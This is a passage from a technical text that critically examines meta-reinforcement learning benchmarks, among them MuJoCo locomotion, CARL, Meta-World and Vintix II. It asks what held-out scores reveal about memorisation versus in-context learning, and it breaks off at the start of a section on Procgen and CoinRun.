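Many tests of meta-reinforcement learning use simulated robots instead of grids. The agent controls a body with several joints in a physics simulator such as MuJoCo. In most of these tests, the body stays the same and the tasks differ only in one number that the agent can't see, such as the speed at which it should run. The tests look much harder than Dark Room because learning to walk at all takes a lot of training.

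### Target speeds, directions and bodies

In the best-known test, a flat two-legged body called the half-cheetah has to run at a hidden target speed. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, use a typical version. (This is a different group from the Liu and colleagues who tested transformers on least squares.) They draw the target g uniformly between 0.1 and 3.0. At each of the 200 steps in an episode, the penalty is the gap between g and the actual speed v:

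r = −|v − g|.

In Ant-Dir, a four-legged robot has to move in a hidden direction, which can be at any angle. In Walker-Param, a walking robot always has to go forward as fast as it can, but its mass, inertia, damping and friction vary from task to task. For each robot, Liu and colleagues train on 45 tasks and test on 5 others.

A related test has only two tasks, running forward and running backward. Training on both leaves no task to hold out, and training on only one gives the agent no reason to learn to adapt. Success can therefore show that the agent recognises which of the two training tasks it has been given, but not that it could adapt to a new one.

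The agent can also find the hidden number easily. The half-cheetah starts practically at rest, so v is close to 0 and the first reward is close to −g. An agent that receives −2.1 on its first step can conclude that it should run at 2.1. Some versions also subtract a penalty for effort, but the penalty depends only on the agent's own action, so the agent can allow for it. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (Melo, 2022) reports that its agent needed only about 20 steps to reach its best performance on a new target speed, and the agent probably spent some of those steps accelerating.

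The agent learns the hard part, running at any chosen speed, during training. At test time it only has to infer which task it faces, as in the racetrack family where only the slipperiness changes.

### How close the new speeds are

Suppose an agent has trained on 100 target speeds drawn uniformly between 0 and 3. The average distance from a new target to the nearest trained one is about

3 / (2 × 100) = 0.015.

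An agent that had only memorised how to run at those 100 speeds would pick the nearest one and lose about 0.015 per step, or 3 points in a 200-step episode. With Liu and colleagues' 45 training speeds, the average distance to the nearest speed is 0.032 and the loss is about 6 points. The best of the eight methods they compared, their own S-ICQL, lost 35 points per episode, and the other seven lost between 55 and 78. A 6-point loss from memorisation would be hard to notice among these scores.

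This makes the test weaker than Dark Room in one respect. Unlike success on held-out goal squares, success on held-out speeds doesn't rule out a memorised list. Neither does success on held-out directions. A new direction is on average about 4 degrees from the nearest of 45 random ones, and an agent that followed the nearest one would lose only about half a per cent of the reward for heading the right way.

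The scores are good evidence for the weakest of the three claims, that the agents adapt. An agent that ignored its rewards and always ran at 1.55, the middle of the range, would be off by 0.725 on average and lose 145 points per episode. All eight methods did much better than that.

### Ordinary learners with a memory

Researchers have built specialised methods for these benchmarks, including MAML and PEARL. MAML looks for starting weights from which a gradient step or two at test time produces a good policy for a new task. PEARL, from *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019), trains an encoder to infer a task variable from recent experience and gives it to the policy as part of the state. To explore, PEARL samples this variable from the encoder's distribution over values that are still plausible.

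In *Meta-Q-Learning*, Fakoor, Chaudhari and colleagues (2019) compared MAML and PEARL with a much simpler agent. They trained it with TD3, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, to maximise average reward over all the training tasks. Their only addition was a small recurrent network that summarised the states, actions and rewards so far. On four standard benchmarks, the agent was competitive with both methods without any weight updates on the test tasks. When it was given only the current state, without the summary, it failed to learn.

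They conclude that "it is not necessary to meta-train policies to do well on existing benchmarks". This conclusion depends partly on terminology. Their agent trains on many tasks and adapts through its memory, much as RL² does, so by the usual broad definition it is doing meta-reinforcement learning. They showed that methods designed specially for meta-reinforcement learning were unnecessary, but the agent still needed to adapt, since it failed without the summary.

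The comparison with MAML and PEARL is somewhat imprecise, because Fakoor and colleagues took the scores for both from published training logs. They say every method used the same evaluation protocol, but also complain that meta-reinforcement learning benchmarks "lack a systematic evaluation procedure". In Ni and colleagues' later comparison, an ordinary recurrent learner also did better on 18 of 21 environments.

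Fakoor and colleagues suggest a reason why MAML might do worse than expected. Write ℓ(θ) for the expected reward on a task with weights θ. MAML maximises the reward after a gradient step of size α, and to first order this is

ℓ(θ + α∇ℓ(θ)) ≈ ℓ(θ) + α‖∇ℓ(θ)‖².

The second term favours weights at which the gradient is large. But the gradient is zero at the best policy for a task, so MAML is pushed towards weights some distance from each task's best policy. This sacrifices some performance so that the policy can improve quickly. An agent that can infer the target from its first few rewards gains little from this trade-off.

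Later work on these benchmarks has often tried to make tasks easier to tell apart. *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Successor Feature Based Context* (2022) calls finding an effective context variable the key challenge and describes one method that pushes the variables for different tasks further apart. This is sensible when the test tasks come from the same family, but it makes the network better at recognising known tasks without teaching it to solve unfamiliar ones.

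Simple methods do well on these benchmarks, and a general learner would too, so a high score is likely whether or not a specialised network contains a general learning algorithm. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the score is little evidence either way.

### Speeds above the training range

A harder version tests the agent on speeds outside the training range. Melo trained agents on target speeds between 0 and 3 and tested them on 20 targets between 3 and 4. His transformer beat the other methods by a good margin. PEARL, the best method on the standard locomotion tests, did badly here. Melo concludes that the other methods had memorised aspects of the training distribution.

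Liu and colleagues trained on the lower part of the speed and direction ranges and tested on the rest. The table gives the average return for five of their eight methods, and higher is better. DPT trains a transformer to predict the best action, IC-IQL adds value learning to Algorithm Distillation, and UNICORN conditions its policy on a learned representation of the task.

| Method | Cheetah, same range | Cheetah, higher speeds | Ant, same range | Ant, higher range of directions |
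|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-ICQL | −35.5 | −83.5 | 813 | 665 |
| IC-IQL | −56.5 | −101.9 | 713 | 540 |
| Algorithm Distillation | −67.4 | −112.5 | 215 | 159 |
| DPT | −78.4 | −137.3 | 591 | 205 |
| UNICORN | −55.3 | −258.4 | 416 | 367 |

Every method did worse outside the training range. UNICORN ranked second of the eight on held-out speeds within that range but last on speeds above it, so the standard test failed to reveal a large difference between methods.

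The scores are hard to interpret without a simple strategy to compare them with. Suppose training stops at a speed of c, and an agent given a higher target always runs at c. If the targets are spread evenly between c and 3, it is off by (3 − c)/2 on average. Leaving aside the time it takes to get up to speed, it loses

200 × (3 − c)/2 = 100 × (3 − c)

points per episode. With c = 1.5 that is 150 points, so S-ICQL's loss of 83.5 would be clearly better. With c = 2.7, which would hold out roughly the top tenth of the range, the simple agent would lose only 30 points and S-ICQL would look poor. The two break even at a c of about 2.2. Part of the drop in the table may also come from the tasks being harder, because a cheetah that starts at rest takes longer to reach a higher speed.

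The split by direction is even less of an extrapolation. The range is a circle, so the highest directions are next to the lowest, and the test directions lie in a gap with training directions on both sides. Even if training left out half the circle, an agent that took the nearest trained direction would on average collect 2/π, or 64 per cent, of the reward for heading in the correct direction. S-ICQL kept 82 per cent of its return. The two percentages are only roughly comparable. Liu and colleagues describe the reward as the cosine of the angle between the ant's velocity and its target direction, but the returns exceed 200, the most a cosine could total in 200 steps, so they must include something else, such as speed.

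Success at higher speeds is also modest evidence because a narrow rule can produce it. An agent could speed up as long as its penalty shrinks and slow down when the penalty grows. This rule works for any target speed the agent can reach, inside or outside the training range, but it would be useless in a maze. Failure is more informative, as it was with PEARL and UNICORN, because it shows that a network hasn't learned even this rule.

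*CARL*, a library of environments with adjustable physics, allows similar tests with other parameters. It has 131 adjustable features, 98 per cent of which affect the dynamics. Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2021) used it to train an agent to land a spacecraft under 100 different gravities, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 3.7 m/s², the gravity of Mars, and a standard deviation of 1.45 m/s². They then tested the agent under the gravity of several planets and the Moon, and counted a body as in distribution if its gravity fell within the central 95 per cent of the training distribution.

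By that rule Pluto is out of distribution, but its gravity of about 0.6 m/s² is only just outside the limit, and the 100 training gravities probably included at least one that low. Earth's gravity is more than four standard deviations above the mean. It is still inside the training support, since a normal distribution gives every value some density, but 100 draws would almost never include a value that high. The support is therefore a poor guide here to which gravities the agent trained on.

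The agent failed least often on Pluto, where low gravity leaves more time to land. It sometimes landed on Earth and Neptune, but crashed more often as gravity increased. Benjamins and colleagues do not expect such agents to generalise to very different environments.

More recently, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) made ten tasks in each of three environments by changing parameters such as pole length, traffic density and gravity (*Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*).

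### When the current state gives the physics away

Benjamins and colleagues trained one version of their lander with gravity as an input and another without it. The second used DQN, which normally chooses each action from the current state alone, so it had no memory from which to infer gravity. It crashed more often on Mars and the Moon than the first, but it could still land. If an agent without memory can succeed at several tasks, success on them is poor evidence that another agent has learned to infer anything.

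Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much there is to infer. They call the quantity predictive headroom. It is the information that the hidden parameter θ adds about the next state s′ when the current state s and action a are already known:

I(θ; s′ | s, a) = E[ D_KL( T_θ(· | s, a) ‖ T̄(· | s, a) ) ].

Here T_θ gives the probabilities of the next state when θ is known. T̄ is the best prediction when θ is unknown, an average of the T_θ weighted by how likely each θ is given the current state and action. The divergence D_KL measures how much worse T̄ predicts the next state than T_θ does, on average.

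A corridor gives a simple example. A hidden wind pushes the agent one square left or one square right at every step, and both are equally likely. At the start, the position contains no information about the wind, so knowing the wind is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). After a while the agent will usually have drifted downwind. If 95 per cent of visits to some square on the right happen under a rightward wind, knowing the wind is worth only

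−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20 nats

there. The agent's position has done the work of a memory.

Smirnov and colleagues tested three environments. In Wind, an agent moves on a small grid while a hidden wind may push it along each axis. In Resistance, the grid is the same but each action fails with a hidden probability of up to 0.9. In Attractor, a hidden force pulls a moving point towards one of four corners. They ran 5,000 episodes of random actions in each setting and calculated three values, given below in nats.

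| Environment | Fixed reference | Visited states, all parameters weighted as at the start | Visited states, parameters weighted by the evidence there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The first column compares the dynamics under a fixed set of states and actions. The second uses the states the agent visited, and the last shows the headroom.

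In Wind, the dynamics differ a lot between parameters, but the headroom is small. The visited states account for a drop of 29 per cent, partly because walls block the wind, and the information each state gives about the wind removes 88 per cent of the remainder. In Attractor, nearly all of the drop comes from this kind of information, since the point's position and velocity indicate which way the force has been pulling it.

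Resistance has little headroom for a different reason. Four of the grid's seven actions, such as picking something up, do nothing in an empty room, so a failed attempt looks the same as a successful one. Even when the agent turns, one success or failure gives only about 0.15 nats of information about the failure rate. Averaging over all actions and positions gives the 0.062 in the table. These tasks are therefore more alike than their failure rates, which range from 0 to 90 per cent, might suggest.

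Smirnov and colleagues then moved the agent to a random position at regular intervals without changing the hidden parameter. If the state had been storing evidence about the parameter, these resets should erase that evidence and raise the headroom. In Wind, the headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411 with a reset every ten steps, and to 0.723 with one every two steps. In Attractor, resetting both position and velocity every ten steps raised it from 0.112 to 0.473. Resetting only the position raised it to 0.143, because the velocity still reflected the force. These results fit the explanation well, but resets also change which states the agent visits, and Smirnov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the two effects.

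Low headroom would explain why a network that infers the physics sometimes predicts barely better than one that doesn't. It also weakens evidence for in-context learning, because an agent that only reacts to its current state could still respond to the hidden physics within an episode. Improvement from one episode to the next is more reliable evidence, because each episode starts from a fresh state and only memory can carry information over.

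Smirnov and colleagues used random actions in all three environments, which are synthetic. A trained agent would visit different states, which might reveal more or less about the physics. Smirnov and colleagues also measured only one-step prediction and trained no policies, so a low value does not prove that an agent could earn high rewards without a memory.

The measure also leaves out rewards. A cheetah's target speed doesn't affect its dynamics, so the headroom in the speed test is exactly zero, even though the agent can't know the target without using its rewards. This need to use rewards is consistent with the failure of Fakoor and colleagues' agent without a memory. Tests with hidden targets require the agent to remember something, even if it is only one number, while tests with randomised physics may not require any memory.

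### Random projections and a change of body

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2023), in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, wanted a frozen network to learn in environments unlike any it had trained on. Their method starts much as Algorithm Distillation does, with learning histories from PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They skipped some of PPO's updates, for example by keeping only every third policy, so that the network would learn to improve faster than PPO had.

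They then made many new tasks from the same recordings. For each task j, they drew two random matrices, Sⱼ and Aⱼ, and replaced every observation s with Sⱼs and every action a with Aⱼa. They left the rewards unchanged.

Suppose an observation is a position of 3 and a speed of 1. In one task the network might receive the position minus twice the speed, followed by three times the speed, which gives (1, 3). In another it might receive the speed, followed by twice the position plus the speed, which gives (1, 7). A network that has learned to read the position from its first input will fail in both. To succeed, a network has to infer from its context window what its inputs mean and what its actions do.

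Projecting observations and actions through matrices widens the task distribution far more than adding target speeds does. A common version of the ant has 27 observations and 8 actions, so its two square matrices contain 27² + 8² = 793 unknown numbers, compared with one for a target speed. Projections can also bring observations of different lengths to a common size, so a network trained on one body can accept observations from another.

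In *Automating AI Research*, Kirsch (2025) reports a related experiment on widening the task distribution in image classification. He trained transformers on randomly transformed pictures of handwritten digits and varied the number of transformations, and so the number of tasks. Transformers trained on few tasks memorised them. Those trained on more learned to identify which training task they were facing, and those trained on very many could also learn tasks they had never seen, including ones made from other sets of images.

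After 99 labelled examples, a network trained only on transformed digits classified the next image correctly 62 per cent of the time on pictures of clothing and 53 per cent on handwritten Japanese characters. Ordinary gradient descent reached 51 and 38 per cent with the same examples. On small colour photographs the network reached only 19 per cent, where guessing would give 10, but gradient descent did no better. This is good evidence that the network learned an algorithm that works beyond the task family it was trained on, though the evidence comes from classification, which doesn't require exploration.

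Kirsch and colleagues report that the frozen network could learn Reacher, Cartpole and HalfCheetah, none of which was in the training distribution. In one case, a network trained on the ant was transferred to Cartpole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. Having learned only to undo the random projections and walk like an ant would not help an agent balance a pole, and neither would knowing a list of speeds or directions. If the agent improves with experience on Cartpole, the likelihood ratio should therefore be far higher than for any held-out speed. This is the best evidence in this group of benchmarks for the second claim, that a network has learned an algorithm that works outside its training family.

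The Cartpole result is not yet strong evidence for a powerful algorithm. Kirsch and colleagues labelled their results across environments "Early results!" in a presentation. Cartpole is also one of the easiest control problems. A weighted sum of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn can balance the pole, and trying weights at random often finds a good set. A network might therefore succeed with a crude rule, such as varying its behaviour and keeping whatever brings more reward. Such a rule would still learn by trial and error on more than one body, but it would be much weaker than PPO.

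A fair test would compare the network with PPO after the same amount of experience and with a second network trained on the same recordings without projections. If the second network also improved on Cartpole, the wider task distribution would not explain the first network's improvement. Neither comparison would show whether the network searches internally.

The three test environments also resemble the ant. In their usual forms, they all have smooth physics, short lists of positions and velocities as observations, and rewards at nearly every step. Kirsch lists ways of generating tasks beyond random projections as important future work. Projections change what the agent observes and how its controls work, but not what it has to achieve, so a network could train on a million projected versions of the ant without ever having to find a key before opening a door.

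## Meta-World: new goal positions against new kinds of manipulation

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. The arm, its controls and the format of its observations stay the same across tasks, but the agent may have to push a puck, open a window or hammer in a screw.

Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) built *Meta-World* because researchers were testing meta-reinforcement learning on tasks that differed only in a running speed or direction. They wrote that agents trained on such tasks "cannot possibly generalize" to entirely new ones. An agent that has never encountered a door, for instance, is unlikely to learn quickly how to open one. Atari games, on the other hand, differ so much that practice on one barely helps with another. Yu and colleagues wanted tasks between these two extremes. All 50 of their tasks combine reaching, pushing and grasping, but a single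 number can't describe the difference between opening a window and pushing a puck.

### Fifty tasks, 2,500 or infinitely many

Formally, a task in Meta-World consists of a reward function, a starting position for the object and a target position. Yu and colleagues call a change of positions parametric variation and a change of job non-parametric variation. They count 50 tasks if each job is one task, 2,500 if each job comes with 50 sets of positions, and infinitely many if the positions can vary continuously. Here, "manipulation" means one of the 50 jobs.

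The benchmark has three splits for meta-reinforcement learning. ML1 uses a single manipulation, with 50 random sets of object and goal positions for training and 50 others for testing. In ML10, the agent trains on ten manipulations and is tested on five others. In ML45, it trains on 45 and is tested on the remaining five. The agent sees neither the goal position nor a label for the manipulation, so it has to work out both from experience.

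ML1 is similar to the tests with hidden target speeds, and an agent that had only memorised the training targets might pass it too. An attempt typically counts as a success if the object ends up within a few centimetres of its target, for example 5 cm. If targets could lie anywhere on a 30 cm square patch of table, a new target would be about 2 cm on average from the nearest of 50 training targets, and more than 5 cm away in only a few per cent of cases. An agent that knew only those 50 targets would therefore nearly always succeed, provided it could find out from its rewards which was nearest. If the targets also varied in height, they would be further apart and the agent would fail more often.

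### Closing a drawer and opening one

How new a held-out manipulation is depends on what it shares with the training ones. Suppose an agent trains on closing a drawer and is tested on opening one. The drawer slides along the same track and the observations have the same format, but the arm can close the drawer just by pushing on the front, while to open it the arm has to catch the handle and pull. An agent that has learned only to push will fail, so this is a bigger change than a new goal position. But if training also included pulling handles or opening windows, the agent may already know the movement and only need to find out that it should pull this object.

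The observation doesn't directly identify the manipulation. It contains 39 numbers, mainly the position of the gripper and the positions and orientations of up to two objects, with nothing to identify the objects. Yu and colleagues point out that closing a drawer and pushing a block can look like nearly the same task for some positions. They see this overlap as helpful because it lets an agent carry over what it learned from one manipulation to another. But the names of manipulations are a poor guide to how different they are, since manipulations of different objects can need the same push, and opening a drawer needs the opposite movement from closing it.

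The rewards help the agent a great deal because, in a typical manipulation, they rise as the gripper nears the object, grasps it and moves it towards the target. An agent could go to the object, try to move it in several directions, and continue with whatever raises the reward. This simple rule might work for closing a drawer and, if the gripper can catch the handle, for opening it. It resembles the half-cheetah's rule of speeding up as long as its penalty shrinks. The manipulation rule is a modest kind of trial-and-error learning, but it would be useless outside tabletop manipulation.

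Success on a new manipulation is therefore better evidence than success at a new position, because an agent can't achieve it by memorising a list of targets. Running the reward-following rule on the held-out manipulations would show whether that rule is enough to succeed on them.

Failure is less informative here than it was for the target speeds. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn all 50 manipulations to some degree with enough practice, but it would make almost no progress in ten episodes. To pass, an agent has to bring both suitable skills and a way of learning from its training. That may be why Yu and colleagues chose training manipulations that resembled the test ones.

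### The original scores

The table shows success rates in per cent from the 2021 revision of the paper, and these rates are now mainly of historical interest. MAML adapts to a new task by changing its weights, while RL² and PEARL keep their weights fixed and rely on recent experience.

| Method | ML10, training manipulations | ML10, new manipulations | ML45, training manipulations | ML45, new manipulations |
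|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4 | 31.6 | 40.7 | 39.9 |
| RL² | 86.9 | 35.8 | 70.0 | 33.3 |
| PEARL | 23.2 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 22.0 |

RL²'s success rate fell by more than half when the manipulations were new. Of the three methods, RL² did best at new goal positions in ML1 and PEARL did worst, but Yu and colleagues saw room for improvement even in ML1.

Meta-World took the scores on new manipulations as a sign of "meaningful generalization". That may be right, but an average over five manipulations can hide large differences between them. An agent that always solves two of them and never solves the other three scores 40 per cent, about what MAML scored on ML45. If those two are the ones most like the training manipulations, the agent may only be reusing what it learned in training.

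Oddly, PEARL did better on ML45's new manipulations than on those it had trained on. Perhaps some of the test manipulations are easy enough to solve with a crude push. The score of an agent that ignores its rewards would help check this, as it did for the target speeds. The figures are also averages of maximum success rates, which inflates the results for all three methods.

### The same names with different rewards

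Researchers who compared later methods on Meta-World were often comparing results on different tasks. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, found that the benchmark's maintainers had at some point replaced its reward functions without documenting the change. Under the original rewards (V1), the reward for picking up and placing a puck started slightly below zero and could reach about 1,200 per step. Under the new ones (V2), it starts at zero and reaches 10 per step once the agent has solved the task. Meta-World defines a task as including its reward function, so the change replaced all 50 tasks but kept their names.

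McLean and colleagues reran Soft Modularization (SM), PaCo and MOORE with both sets of rewards, and the table gives their success rates in per cent. In the MT10 and MT50 splits, agents train and test on the same 10 or 50 manipulations, so the results don't measure adaptation, but they do show how much the rewards matter.

| Split and source of the score | SM | PaCo | MOORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT10, as published | 71.8 | 85.4 | 88.7 |
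| MT10, rerun with V1 | 71.4 | 26.2 | 61.4 |
| MT10, rerun with V2 | 84.9 | 73.6 | 83.2 |
| MT50, as published | 61.0 | 57.3 | 72.9 |
| MT50, rerun with V1 | 60.6 | 18.6 | 61.2 |
| MT50, rerun with V2 | 65.8 | 58.4 | 65.3 |

In the published figures, MOORE scored 17 points higher than SM on MT10. In the reruns, SM scored slightly higher than MOORE with V2 and 10 points higher with V1. Most of MOORE's apparent lead came from comparing its V2 score with SM's V1 score.

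The scale of the rewards affects RL² at test time as well as during training, because the network receives rewards as inputs. McLean and colleagues found that RL² did much worse on new manipulations with the V1 reward function than with V2, probably because the rewards weren't scaled down before they reached the network. MAML did about equally well with both. A low score for RL² under V1 is therefore weak evidence about whether recurrent networks can learn new manipulations.

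Even with V2, MAML and RL² achieved only what McLean and colleagues describe as modest results on ML10 and ML45, with no statistical difference between the two methods. McLean and colleagues gave each agent ten episodes to adapt and then measured its success on the five held-out manipulations. Current methods struggle less with ML1, and the team wants future benchmarks to fill the gap between new positions and new manipulations.

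They also added an intermediate split, ML25, and found that MAML's success was about the same whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 manipulations. More variety might still help, since 45 manipulations may be too few. In some of the regression experiments, transformers needed thousands of training tasks before they generalised.

### Vintix and the goals that moved

*Vintix* (2025) trained a network on a much broader set of tasks, 87 in all, from several domains including Meta-World. It used Algorithm Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate records of improving behaviour. On Door-Unlock, a held-out manipulation in which the arm turns a lock, the network reached 47 per cent of the expert's score. On Bin-Picking, in which the arm has to grasp a puck in one bin and put it in another, the network did no better than random actions.

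*Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, later reported a fault in this work. The goal in Meta-World had moved between episodes, in both the training data and the tests. Vintix had inherited this set-up from an earlier agent, JAT, as had REGENT, a 2025 system that looks up relevant demonstrations when it chooses an action.

An agent in Dark Room could find the goal again by returning to where it last found a reward, but only because the goal hadn't moved. If the goal moves at every reset, knowing its old position is useless. Better scores in later episodes then can't show that the agent has learned where the goal is, which is what ML1 was designed to test.

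The fault also gave the networks far more goal positions to train on. The corrected data for Vintix II contain about 15 recordings of each Meta-World manipulation, each with 1,000 episodes. If every recording keeps one goal, the network trains on about 15 goals per manipulation. With a new goal in every episode, the same amount of data would contain about 15,000. With that many goals on the imaginary 30 cm square patch of table, a new goal would be about a millimetre from the nearest training goal, compared with about 4 cm for 15 goals, so hardly any test position would be new in a useful sense.

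The fault makes the 47 per cent on Door-Unlock hard to interpret as learning over several episodes, but it doesn't account for the score, since the network had not trained on that manipulation with any goal.

### What Vintix II learned to do

Polubarov and colleagues trained Vintix II, a 928-million-parameter transformer, on 209 tasks in ten domains, including robot hands, driving and building heating. They kept the Meta-World goals the same between episodes and replaced Algorithm Distillation with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which learns to predict a demonstrator's actions.

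In training, the network receives a shuffled collection of observations, actions and rewards from one task, along with a new observation, and has to predict what that task's demonstrator would do next. The demonstrators act with varying amounts of noise, so the collections include poor behaviour. The natural way to predict well is to infer which task the collection comes from and act like its demonstrator, so the training objective directly rewards task inference.

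Polubarov and colleagues looked for signs of inference in the network's actions. They repeatedly sampled an action for the same observation while increasing the context from nothing to 500 steps of demonstration. The actions varied widely at first and then became concentrated, as expected if the agent was narrowing down the possible tasks. This is decent evidence of inference, but it doesn't show what the network does when none of the tasks it learned fits.

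In online testing, the network starts with an empty context and fills it with its own attempts and rewards. In prompted testing, it starts with 2,500 steps from an expert performing the task, or 25 episodes in Meta-World.

The test goals differed from the training goals, so the scores on the 45 training manipulations measure adaptation to new positions. The table compares them with the scores on ML45's five new manipulations. A score of 0 matches random actions and 1 matches the demonstrator. The averages are unweighted means of the published task scores, and the second column is a judgement based on Yu and colleagues' descriptions.

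| Manipulation at test | Similar training manipulation | Online | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 familiar ones, new positions (average) | The same ones | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Lock a door | Turn off a faucet | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Unlock a door | Turn on a faucet | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Insert the gripper into a hole | Reach a position | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Move a puck between bins | Pick and place a puck | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Close a box with its cover | Place a nut on a peg | 0.0 | 0.0 |
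| Five new ones (average) | | 0.18 | 0.58 |

These scores measure reward, and an arm can earn some reward without finishing the job, so they can't be compared directly with the success rates from 2021. But the gap between new positions and new manipulations remains.

Polubarov and colleagues report 85 per cent for the familiar manipulations in online testing, which is higher than the 0.71 in the table. Their figure is an interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the scores. Eleven of the 45 manipulations scored below 0.5, and leaving out the lowest quarter of scores removes most of these failures.

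The network had trained on all 11 of the tasks it failed. On picking and placing a puck, for instance, it scored 0.1 online and 1.0 with a prompt. With prompts, it matched or beat the demonstrator on all 45 tasks. It could evidently produce the right movements but often failed to find them by trial and error.

The results for locking and unlocking a door suggest the same weakness. One task needs a clockwise turn and the other an anticlockwise turn, and training included turning a faucet in both directions. A network that tried both directions and kept the one that earned reward should do about equally well on both door tasks, but the trained network scored 0.6 on one and 0.2 on the other. Other differences between the two tasks could account for some of this gap.

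The online score of 0.2 for unlocking is also lower than the 47 per cent reported for the first Vintix, even though the later model trained on more than twice as many tasks. The comparison is unreliable because the way goals reset changed, but it gives no sign that the additional tasks helped the network learn unlocking by trial and error.

### Sorting the 46 held-out tasks

Only five of the 46 tasks that Polubarov and colleagues held out come from Meta-World. Their appendix shows that more than half of the 46 are familiar tasks with a new parameter, although they call all of them entirely unseen. The next table sorts the 46 tasks and lists how many reached at least half of the demonstrator's score.

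| Domain | What is new at test | Tasks | Online, at least 0.5 | Prompted, at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial-Benchmark | Higher setpoint | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| CityLearn | Month | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SinerGym | Weather | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| MetaDrive | Road layout or obstacles | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| ControlGym, aircraft and cable | Version of a familiar system | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **New parameters** | | **26** | **24** | **26** |
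| Meta-World | Manipulation | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Bi-DexHands | Job for two robot hands | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Kinetix | Two-dimensional physics problem | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| HumEnv | Humanoid pose or movement | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| ControlGym, Schrödinger | Equation to control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **New kinds of task** | | **20** | **2** | **5** |

In online testing, the network passed this mark on 24 of 26 tasks with new parameters but on only 2 of 20 new kinds of task. An average over all 46 tasks would mostly reflect how many of each type the designers chose.

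Some of the sorting is debatable, though changing it wouldn't alter the overall pattern. One of the two online successes was Kinetix's arm-hard task, and training included three other arm tasks. Training also included an easier version of the Kinetix walker, though the network scored only 0.2 on the harder one. In Bi-DexHands, the network trained on closing a door inward and was tested on closing one outward, where it did worse than random actions. Its architecture couldn't run another of the five Bi-DexHands tasks because no training task had the same input and output sizes, so Polubarov and colleagues gave that task a zero. One of the three humanoid tasks also appears among the training results, perhaps by mistake.

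The tasks with new parameters vary in how far they are from training. Industrial-Benchmark simulates machinery such as turbines, and its setpoint ran from 0 to 75 in training and from 80 to 100 at test. All five test tasks are therefore outside the training range, and the network still matched the demonstrator on each. In SinerGym, the network controls the temperature of buildings it has trained on, but in mixed weather instead of hot or cool. Some of the driving tests may be even closer to training. Judging by their names, two of the four test roads also appear in training, one with traffic cones added for the test and the other with them removed.

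High scores on these tasks don't necessarily show adaptation, since a fixed policy may cope with a small change. On the training tasks in four domains, including MetaDrive and ControlGym, the network was close to the demonstrator's level from the first episode, so it had little left to learn in later ones. Running the network with its context wiped after every step would show how much it depends on experience.

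A separate test on simulated bodies in MuJoCo shows how a high score can mislead. Polubarov and colleagues changed gravity by 10 per cent and made the surrounding medium more viscous. Without a prompt, the network scored 1.0 on ten of 11 bodies. But the demonstrators' own scores had often fallen, from 1,000 to 222 in the case of the inverted pendulum. This suggests that nobody had retrained them for the new physics. If so, a score of 1.0 means that the network matched an expert that had not adapted either.

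### Demonstrations in place of trial and error

Prompted and online scores measure different things. A prompt of expert demonstrations shows the network what to do, so it can find a similar situation in the prompt and copy the expert's action without using the rewards. REGENT is built around this kind of lookup.

Copying can still be hard because the arm will not be in exactly the same position as in the demonstrations, so the network has to adjust. With a prompt, the score for inserting the gripper into a hole rose from 0.1 to 1.0, which shows that the network can use demonstrations of a manipulation it never trained on. The score for moving a puck between bins stayed at 0.0 even after 25 demonstrations, although with a prompt the network could pick and place a puck in the familiar version.

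On the five new Meta-World manipulations, Polubarov and colleagues report a prompted score 8.2 per cent higher than REGENT's, with 25 demonstrations for each system. The comparison is rough because the REGENT scores come from its own paper, which scored some tasks against weaker demonstrators and let the goals move. Because both systems were learning from demonstrations, the higher score is little evidence about in-context reinforcement learning.

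Polubarov and colleagues also report that the network did about as well in online testing as in prompted testing in eight of the ten domains. That alone isn't strong evidence for trial and error, because a network can match its prompted score by doing badly in both tests. In HumEnv it averaged 0.1 in both, and in Kinetix about 0.3. It did worse online in the other two domains, Meta-World and Bi-DexHands, where every held-out task was a new manipulation. Polubarov and colleagues acknowledge that the network's ability to explore at test time "remain[s] limited".

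Only the online results therefore bear on whether the network contains a general learning algorithm, and they are mostly poor on new kinds of task. Polubarov and colleagues could make the prompted results more informative by scrambling the rewards in the expert prompts and leaving everything else alone. If the network still scored close to 1 on locking the door, unlocking it and inserting the gripper, it would not have needed the rewards to learn those tasks.

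## Procedurally generated levels and worlds: Procgen and XLand

People wrote each of Meta-World's 50 manipulations by hand. In procedural generation, a program creates the levels. It uses a number called a seed to make every choice a level designer would make, such as where the walls go and how many enemies there are. The same seed always produces the same level, and different seeds nearly always produce different levels. A game with 32-bit seeds can have about 4.3 billion levels, but all of them follow the same rules.

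Researchers first used generated levels to check whether agents were memorising their training levels. DeepMind later also generated some of the rules, and claimed this had led to "a general in-context learning algorithm".

### How many levels an agent can memorise

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the far left of a level and earns a reward only by collecting a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle kills the agent. The program assigns each level a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects its length and number of obstacles.

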